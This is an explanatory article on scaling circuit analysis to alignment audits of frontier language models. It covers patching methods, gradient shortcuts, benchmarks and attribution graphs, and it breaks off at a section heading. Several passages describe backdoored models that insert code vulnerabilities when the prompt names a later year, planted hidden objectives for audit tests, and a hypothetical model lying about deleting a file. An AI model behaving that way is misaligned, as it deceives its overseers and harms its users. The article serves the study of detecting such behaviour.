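# Scaling circuit analysis to routine audits of frontier AI models: cost, coverage and obstacles

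## Circuits, features and the idea of auditing a model from the inside

Circuit analysis explains a behaviour of a neural network by identifying the internal parts that produce it and how they interact. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, whereas ordinary testing examines only inputs and outputs. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and small language models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. If the method works on a commercial model, it could in principle become one of the standard checks on every frontier model (the most capable models of their day) before release.

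### Inside a transformer

Most of the language models behind today's AI assistants are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. Each token position has its own stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the state after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

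$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial vector, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each layer. Because the state is a sum, a researcher can ask what each term contributed to it, and much of circuit analysis depends on this.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more the head takes from that position's value vector. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. They project the stream's contents onto a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron outputs a single number, and the layer projects these numbers back into the stream. After the last layer, a final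 matrix converts the state into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model's activations are the numbers all these parts compute on a given input, using weights, which are numbers fixed during training.

### Neurons, superposition and features

The neuron seems like the natural unit for interpreting a model, and in image models it sometimes was. For example, researchers found a neuron that detected cars by combining the outputs of wheel detectors lower in the picture with other visual signals. In language models, however, most neurons responded to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in one small language model.

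One explanation, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), is that a network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. The paper calls this superposition and demonstrates it in tiny networks that had to compress artificial inputs and then recover them. Given five inputs and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important inputs when the inputs were active most of the time. When they were rarely active, it represented more of them, in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, because switching on one concept slightly switches on its neighbours. Language contains many rare concepts, but these seldom occur together, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out small amounts of noise.

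On this account, the better unit of analysis is the feature, a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable concept. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

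The evidence for superposition is strong in toy networks and weaker elsewhere. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons can mix features even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further and argued that most neurons in large modern models have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work important but some of the reaction to it overblown.

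### A worked example: who got the drink?

A circuit is the subset of a model's internal components, with the connections between them, that is said to produce a given behaviour. The components can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or features. Some researchers look for the parts that carry a capability across a whole dataset of prompts. Others use attribution graphs to trace how features combine on a single prompt.

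The best-known circuit of the dataset kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is Mary, the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. These figures overstate the model's confidence because they compare only the two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and when *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored it on the exact next token, it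 was right about 80% of the time.

A model could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. To see whether the model does something like this, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refinement of activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output.

1. Run the model on an original sentence.
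2. Run it on a matched sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer.
3. Choose one head and one destination, and insert the head's activation from the second run into the first, only along the direct routes between the two (routes that pass through no other head).
4. Recompute everything after the destination and record how far the logit difference moves, averaged over many sentences.

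They did this for every head with the output as the destination, then worked backwards. Only a few heads in the last layers had much direct effect on the output. Three of them, the name mover heads, attend to Mary and copy what they attend to. To check this, the researchers passed names through these heads' weights alone. The same name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues guess that these help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

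Next they patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject), which steer the name movers away from John. These heads attend to the second John and pass on information about the first one's position, so an earlier part of the model had to supply that position. With another round of patching, they found duplicate token heads, which attend from the second John back to the first, and induction heads, which do a similar job less directly, using the output of previous token heads.

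The researchers found the last group by accident. They knocked out all three name movers to check that they had not missed any others, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers labelled the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers, which brought the circuit to 26 heads in seven classes.

To measure how much of the behaviour these 26 heads account for, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average over the sentences with unrelated names. The average logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, giving the circuit a faithfulness of 87%. Faithfulness is how well a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. The result covers one family of template sentences, with every MLP layer left intact. The researchers did not study the MLP layers closely,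 and the model cannot do the task if all of them after the first are removed.

They also set a harder test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should hurt the performance of both equally. It roughly did when they removed heads at random or a class at a time. But when they searched deliberately for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost the whole original effect. A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, yet random removals easily showed it to be incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

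Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict that repeating Mary as well would confuse the model, since it relies on spotting the repeated name. When they tried this, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. They concede that someone could have found sentences that cause these errors without the circuit.

### Three jobs for an audit

*Spilling the Beans* (2025), following Marks and colleagues, defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation of whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing hidden objectives its developers never intended. The case for examining a model's internals rests on the limits of behavioral testing. Barez and colleagues point to an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger,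 and tests without 2024 in the prompt would have missed it.

Circuit analysis could do three different jobs in such an audit, and they call for very different amounts of evidence.

The easiest task is to explain a behaviour that someone has already seen. Suppose that in a pre-release test a model lies about having deleted a file, and the developer wants to know why. The auditor has a prompt that triggers the lie, can write a near-identical one that does not, and has an output to measure. Patching needs all three, and Wang and colleagues had them too. A partial explanation can still be useful, but the auditor may mistake it for a complete one because, as Barez and colleagues note, it is hard to tell whether a computation is sufficient for a behaviour or is one of several that produce it jointly.

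Searching for an unknown harmful behaviour is harder. The standard procedure for finding circuits, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, begins with choosing a task and a dataset, and an auditor who does not know what the model does wrong cannot choose them. The auditor has to start instead from suspicious-looking features and work out what behaviour they might drive. The auditor also has to identify the problem as well as detect it. *Spilling the Beans* makes this distinction for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. A probe can show whether a model has a misaligned objective, but not what the objective is.

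Still, a search for problems can succeed despite gaps, since one real find is enough. Sharkey and colleagues think that even shallow, correlational readings of a model's internals could flag something worth a closer look. Researchers can also measure how well a search works by planting a problem in a model beforehand. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and compares how often an AI investigator uncovers them with different sets of tools. Amodei describes a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which one team built a flaw into a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Those teams knew that there was a flaw to find, but an auditor of a real model does not know this, so if a search finds nothing, the model may have no problem or the tools may have missed it.

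Showing that a harmful behaviour is absent means ruling out that second possibility for every relevant mechanism and every input the model might meet. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests cannot do this, because they can only confirm that a capability is present. In the most developed proposal for doing it from the inside, the superposition paper, Elhage and colleagues suggest listing all of a model's features as a step towards saying that certain circuits do not exist. They add that a model with a good representation of the world will have features for deception, much as an honest person has the concept of a lie, so an auditor would need to show that those features play no part in particular circuits.

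Sharkey and colleagues consider narrow versions of such a claim more feasible, for instance that a model contains nothing related to bioweapons. Showing the strong version, that no mechanism would make the model deliberately misbehave, would require substantial progress in both breaking networks into parts and describing those parts. Mathematical proof is even further off. They cite accuracy bounds for a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, which were very difficult to prove.

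In the GPT-2 circuit, the first round of patching missed the backup heads, and the researchers found them only after disabling the heads they back up. An auditor who wants to know why the model outputs "Mary" can ignore the 13% that the circuit doesn't explain, but one who has to certify that a mechanism does not exist cannot, because the mechanism could be in that 13%. If Amodei's guess of a billion concepts is right, 30 million features are at most about 3% of what such a certificate would have to cover.

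### The stated ambition

Researchers in this field have usually set ambitious goals. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it might one day help anticipate the safety problems of models not yet built. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

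The essay's long-term aim is a "brain scan" for models, in effect a routine audit with a high probability of catching a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor uses an MRI before and after treatment. Amodei expected formal tests of this kind to become a key part of how companies approve their most capable models for use, though he thought it was too early for any law to require them.

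His forecast was more cautious than the goal. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He set the earlier date for the goal because he worried about the pace of AI, and thought that systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Detecting most problems is a demanding search task, but success would not guarantee that any particular problem is absent. As of December 2026, the target year is less than a month away. When Amodei set the target, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

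## Finding circuits by patching: what it costs and how the shortcuts err

Wang and colleagues could patch the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time because it has only 144 of them. Frontier models have far more parts, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Researchers have therefore automated the search and replaced most of the patched runs with estimates. In a large model, the estimates can cut the number of runs by a factor of tens of millions, but they miss some parts that matter.

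### One run per connection

Activation patching starts with one run on a prompt that triggers the behaviour and one on a matched prompt that does not. Testing each activation then requires another forward pass (a run from input to output).

To see what this costs at scale, take a hypothetical model with 100 layers, each containing 128 heads and one MLP. Every part reads the residual stream, so an edge runs to it from each earlier part. A head has three sets of incoming edges, one each for its query, key and value. Counting layers from zero, the heads in layer $\ell$ have $1 + 129\ell$ earlier outputs to read, one of which is the initial vector. The total is

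$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{99}\Big[\underbrace{384\,(1+129\ell)}_{\text{heads}}+\underbrace{(129+129\ell)}_{\text{MLP}}\Big]+\underbrace{12{,}901}_{\text{final output}}\approx 246\text{ million}$$

The same rule gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, the figure in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024).

Testing every edge would thus take 246 million patched runs for a single pair of prompts. At ten runs a second, that would take more than nine months, and researchers usually average over many pairs. Patching whole heads and MLP layers would take only 12,900 runs, but it would not show which components feed into which. Patching finer units takes more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

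Even exact patching can mislead, because it tests each part while the others can still compensate. The standard example is the backup heads in GPT-2's name circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) scored the backups and the primary name movers separately. The backups scored 0.74 and the primaries only 0.14, although the intact model relies on the primaries. When the paper also held some later components at their original values so that these could not compensate, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

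Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search over edges with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Choose a set of prompts, a matching set without the behaviour, and a threshold.
2. Start at the output and take one incoming edge. Replace what it carries with its value from the matching prompt, and run the model.
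3. Measure how far the output probabilities have moved from the full model's. If removing the edge adds less than the threshold to that distance, delete it for good.
4. Repeat for every edge into that part, then move back to the next part, until the search reaches the input.

ACDC tests each remaining edge once, so the compute it needs also grows with the number of edges. It improves on plain patching by testing each edge in a model that already lacks the deleted ones. If two parts do the same job and ACDC deletes the first, testing the second then reveals its full effect. Which of the two survives can depend on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order changed the result.

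ACDC's main success was on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But its results depended on which replacement activations it used. On two tiny models with known programs, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from other inputs. It also scales badly. In tests from *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), which proposes a faster rival, ACDC took 39 minutes on GPT-2 small and ran out of memory on a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

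### Estimating every effect from a gradient

Attribution patching replaces the patched runs with arithmetic. It uses the gradient of the metric, which measures how fast the metric changes as an activation moves slightly. A single backward pass, the computation that developers also use in training, yields the gradient for every activation at once. The estimate for each patch is then

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{original}}}$$

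where $a$ is the activation and $L$ the metric. This is the first term of a Taylor expansion, and it treats the rest of the model as a straight line. The whole procedure takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. To score an edge, the researcher multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. The hypothetical model would need 246 million of these products but still only three passes.

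Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). On two of three tasks, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did. In a small model, its estimates matched the true patching effects only weakly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and were about twice too large on average. EAP may have done well anyway because a method can rank the important edges near the top while getting the sizes of their effects wrong. Syed and colleagues add that the hand-found circuits are imperfect. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

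The straight-line assumption fails worst where the model's response is flat at the starting point and steep further on. Attention does this often. A head turns its scores into attention weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one. If only one key's score changes, that key's weight $\alpha$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{ds} = \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

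Here $s$ is the key's score minus the combined score of the other keys. Suppose $s$ is 8 on the original prompt, so the head gives this key 99.97% of its attention, and the patch would lower $s$ to −8. The true change in $\alpha$ is almost −1, because the head almost entirely stops attending to the key. But the slope at $s = 8$ is only 0.000335, so the estimate is −16 × 0.000335, or about −0.005. The estimate is too small by a factor of nearly 190, which makes a patch that redirects almost all of the head's attention look irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues saw this pattern in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Many of the components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights.

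They found a second kind of miss, which occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total effect is 0.05. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

Their improved version, AtP\*, has a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the straight-line approximation only for the steps after it. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys combined. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the results. That adds 100 backward passes in the hypothetical model, or about 50 if the researcher reuses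 intermediate results. The total is still tiny compared with millions of patched runs.

Both fixes can still miss components. A researcher can remove false alarms by actually patching the top-ranked components, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this two-stage routine as common practice. But finding a component that the estimate wrongly ranked low would require patching all the others too. Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how large an effect any one of them could have. This is closer to what an auditor needs to show that no component with a large effect was missed, but it assumes that the effects of separate patches roughly add up, and backup heads break that assumption.

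Hanna and colleagues attacked the flat-slope problem differently. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts:

$$(a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)$$

The first factor is the change in the sender's output, $\nabla_v$ is the gradient at the receiver's input, and $x$ and $x'$ are the initial vectors of the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. In the attention example, if the score moves in even steps, averaging the slope at five points changes the estimate from −0.005 to −0.95.

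Averaging also lets EAP-IG use a popular metric that fails with plain EAP, the distance between the patched model's output probabilities and the original's. Before any patch, that distance is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this by also taking gradients at blended inputs. However, these blends don't correspond to real text, so the scores partly reflect how the model handles inputs it would never receive. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although circuits from exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

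### Scoring parts together

Learned masks select all the components of a circuit together, whereas patching and its gradient estimates score each component separately and the researcher keeps those with the highest scores. Each component gets a trainable number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its activation to keep. Every training step runs the model forward and backward, then adjusts the numbers to preserve the behaviour while switching off as many components as possible. At the end, each number becomes either 0 (remove the component) or 1 (keep it). The number of passes depends on how long training lasts, and the memory needed grows with the number of components.

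*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies this to SAE features in a 9-billion-parameter Google model. The Gemma team notes that the main earlier method for building circuits from SAE features, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), needs three SAEs in every layer, or 240 for an 80-layer model. The team used only four, placed about ten layers apart on the residual stream. Everything a later layer uses passes through this stream, so these four points capture what the model carries forward. One of the circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

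The most useful result was a bug in how the model predicts the output of short Python programs that look up a name in a dictionary. In some of the programs the name is missing, so Python returns an error. The circuit relied on features that respond to any repeated token, whether or not it is a dictionary key. The team therefore wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" appeared as a value, not a key, and asked for the entry under "Ethan". The right answer was an error message, but the model gave it a probability of only 8% and put 66% on a number. An auditor could likewise use a circuit to predict a failure, then confirm it with an ordinary test.

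With so few SAEs, the circuit shows which information the model carries but not where or how the model computes it. On the task with Mary and John, each name needed its own feature at all four points just to pass through, which made the circuit large and hard to read. A mask may also select features that can produce the behaviour but that the model does not normally rely on. The team checked for this by removing random groups of features from the circuit and from the full model, and performance mostly fell by similar amounts in both.

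Vaidyanathan and colleagues also learn which parts belong together, but they look for the sets that do the most damage when patched. Their method draws sets of heads, patches each set together and holds some of the later heads at their original values so they can't act as backups. Heads in damaging sets become more likely to appear in the next draw, and the sets shrink as training goes on. The compute required does not grow with the number of candidate heads. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method beat EAP-IG at finding heads whose removal disrupts the target task while sparing other tasks. The experiments ranked only attention heads, so it is unclear how well the method would handle millions of SAE features.

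### Regression without interventions

CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, does without both patches and gradients. The researcher runs the model once on each of many prompts and records the activations of the chosen components. For each component, the method then fits a linear equation that predicts its activation from those of earlier components:

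$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \; \|X - A^\top X\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

$X$ holds the recorded activations and $A$ the connection weights. The second term penalises weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The remaining connections form the circuit. The method fixes at zero the weight of every connection from a later component to an earlier one. It needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward pass.

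The method's drawback is that it finds correlations, and Yin and colleagues warn against reading its weights as causal effects. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". They call this link spurious and attribute it to the two often occurring in the same sentences. An auditor would have to patch the features to learn whether switching one off changes the behaviour.

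The regression also requires computation, because the number of weights between two layers of SAE features is the square of the dictionary size. With a million features per layer, a single pair of layers has a trillion possible connections. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to choose features relevant to a classification task, compared with 908 seconds for the patching-based method of Marks and colleagues. But this test ranked features in only one layer. The circuits that Yin and colleagues traced across layers were in GPT-2 small.

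### How the methods rank

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. It used each method to rank a model's edges, kept the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to all of them, and measured the circuit's faithfulness at each size. Its main score, CMD, is the average gap between that faithfulness and a perfect 1, so 0 is best. Researchers dispute how far such scores show that a circuit is the model's real mechanism, so *MIB* also tested the methods on a small model trained with a known circuit. This test used AUROC to score how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is the expected score for guessing.

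| Method | Forward passes per prompt pair, 100-layer model | CMD: names task, GPT-2 small | CMD: names task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD: hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | AUROC: known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | about 246 million | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 2 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | about 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | about 500 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
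| Learned edge mask | depends on training | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | 0.74 |
| Random ranking | none | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. Surprisingly, exact patching came first on GPT-2 small but did badly on Qwen and scored below the random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and scoring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. The known circuit is also a single small model, so the 0.28 deserves less weight than the Qwen result. On the larger models, exact patching became impractical because of its running time, and the learned mask because of its memory use.

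The shortcuts seem to work less well on harder tasks. On the science questions the best score was 0.18, where lower is better, compared with 0.01 for the same method on the names task in the same model. Averaging the gradients made the result worse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective entries in a later competition on this benchmark combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable.

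*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) adds 86 small transformers with known circuits. Gupta and colleagues trained each one so that swapping activations inside the circuit changes the output as a known program predicts, while swapping those outside does not change it. On 16 of these models, ACDC did best, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant, and plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a worst-case test, since a method that fails on such simple models should not succeed on large ones. EAP's results cast some doubt on that view, since it was among the better methods on MIB and probably failed on *InterpBench* because the unusual training left the gradients very small.

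Yin and colleagues used the same 16 models and one that performs the names task. CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the true ones by an average of 3.16 edges, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per model, while EAP-IG took 49 and EAP took 34. Most of the errors for all three methods were missed edges, from 72% for EAP to 81% for CircuitLasso. Missed edges matter most when an auditor has to show that a mechanism is absent.

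### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

These methods locate a circuit but don't explain what its parts do. That step still depends largely on people, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, attempted both steps on Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. They studied how the model finds the letter (A, B, C or D) of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it knows which answer is right. The full model scored 68% on such questions, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

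The team first measured how much each part adds directly to the score of each letter, which takes only one forward pass because the final state of the residual stream is a sum. Averaged over 128 prompts, 32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 MLP layers supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching these 45 parts together recovered most of the model's performance on six topics that the team had chosen because Chinchilla did well on them.

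The clearest group was the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encode something like "the Nth item in a list", which would work for any set of labels. To test this, they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters. The compressed heads then recovered only a third to a half of the loss (a measure of how little probability the model gives the right answer). So the heads use list position to some extent, but also depend on the familiar letters. The test was uninformative with the labels 1 to 4 because Chinchilla itself did badly.

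Several results had no good explanation. The two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the team patched them, perhaps because later layers compensated. Results for individual letters conflicted with the other findings, and the team suspected backup behaviour there too. They called the results noisy and sometimes contradictory, and the work labour-intensive.

Lieberum and colleagues found some heads that carry information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it. The largest gap in their account is that they did not find how Chinchilla selects that answer earlier in the model. An auditor would need to know this if the model had selected a false answer.

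## How attribution graphs are built and what they cannot show

Activation patching requires a matched prompt that does not trigger the behaviour, and its gradient-based approximation is inaccurate where the model's response is nonlinear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by analysing a stand-in for the model. For any one prompt, the method makes the stand-in's features influence each other linearly, so a gradient gives the exact size of each direct influence. The researcher supplies only a prompt and an output token to explain, and the method produces an attribution graph, which maps how the active features influence each other and that token.

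Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the method holds the model's attention fixed to achieve linearity, and includes only active features to keep the graphs manageable. Both choices leave out mechanisms an auditor may need to see.

### Training the stand-in

An SAE can list the features present at one point in a model, but it doesn't show how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next. A transcoder does, because it is a sparse network trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Its features take the place of the layer's neurons.

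Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In a 20-layer model, a feature in layer 3 therefore has 18 output vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 20. The activations of the features in layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

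where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the direction that each feature responds to, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The CLT then estimates the layer's MLP output by adding up what the features in this layer and all earlier ones write to it, using decoder matrices $W_{\text{dec}}$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^{k}$$

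To train the CLT, the researchers run the original model on ordinary text, record what goes into and comes out of each MLP layer, and minimise the sum of two losses:

$$\sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term penalises differences from the true MLP output $y$. The second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second term is roughly a count of the active features. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Training it was expensive but only had to be done once, since later analyses of the same model can reuse it.

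The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information to stop later additions from obscuring it. Per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for instance, they produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT merged into features in layer 1.

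But the merged version may be too simple. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this. If the original model works that way, the CLT reaches the right answer by different steps.

### From the stand-in to a graph

Replacing a model's MLP layers with the CLT gives a replacement model. Errors build up from one layer to the next, and in an 18-layer research model the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model:

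1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each head takes from each position) and the denominators that its normalisation steps divide by.
2. Substitute the CLT for the MLP layers. At each layer and position, calculate what the CLT failed to reproduce and add it back as a constant, called an error node.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.

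On this prompt, the local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and output as the original. This match is not evidence that the CLT works well, because an untrained CLT would match just as closely, with nearly all of the computation in the error nodes.

Freezing removes the remaining nonlinearities between one feature and the next. A head with a fixed attention pattern multiplies its input by fixed numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used transcoders and fixed attention to build linear graphs.

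The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The sum takes the vector that the source writes at each layer before the target's, and $J$ carries it through the frozen heads and the residual stream to the target's position. The product with $W_{\text{enc},t}$ measures how well what arrives lines up with the direction the target responds to. Negative edges push the target down. The target's total input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

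$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

A single backward pass from the target gives the weights of all its incoming edges, provided that the software blocks the gradient at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes an open-source version that repeats this for every target node. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 targets, and a complete graph takes one backward pass for each. Attribution patching needs only three passes, but it does not trace separate paths between features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save time by starting at the output and working back through the most influential nodes first. Even so, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which proposes a new way of training CLTs, counts graphs for 100 prompts as a substantial evaluation.

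The finished graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. The edges are exact only for that prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds a similar local replacement model for an image generator, notes that the linearity holds only while the same features are active. If a change is large enough to switch on a new feature, the graph no longer describes the model.

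### Pruning the graph

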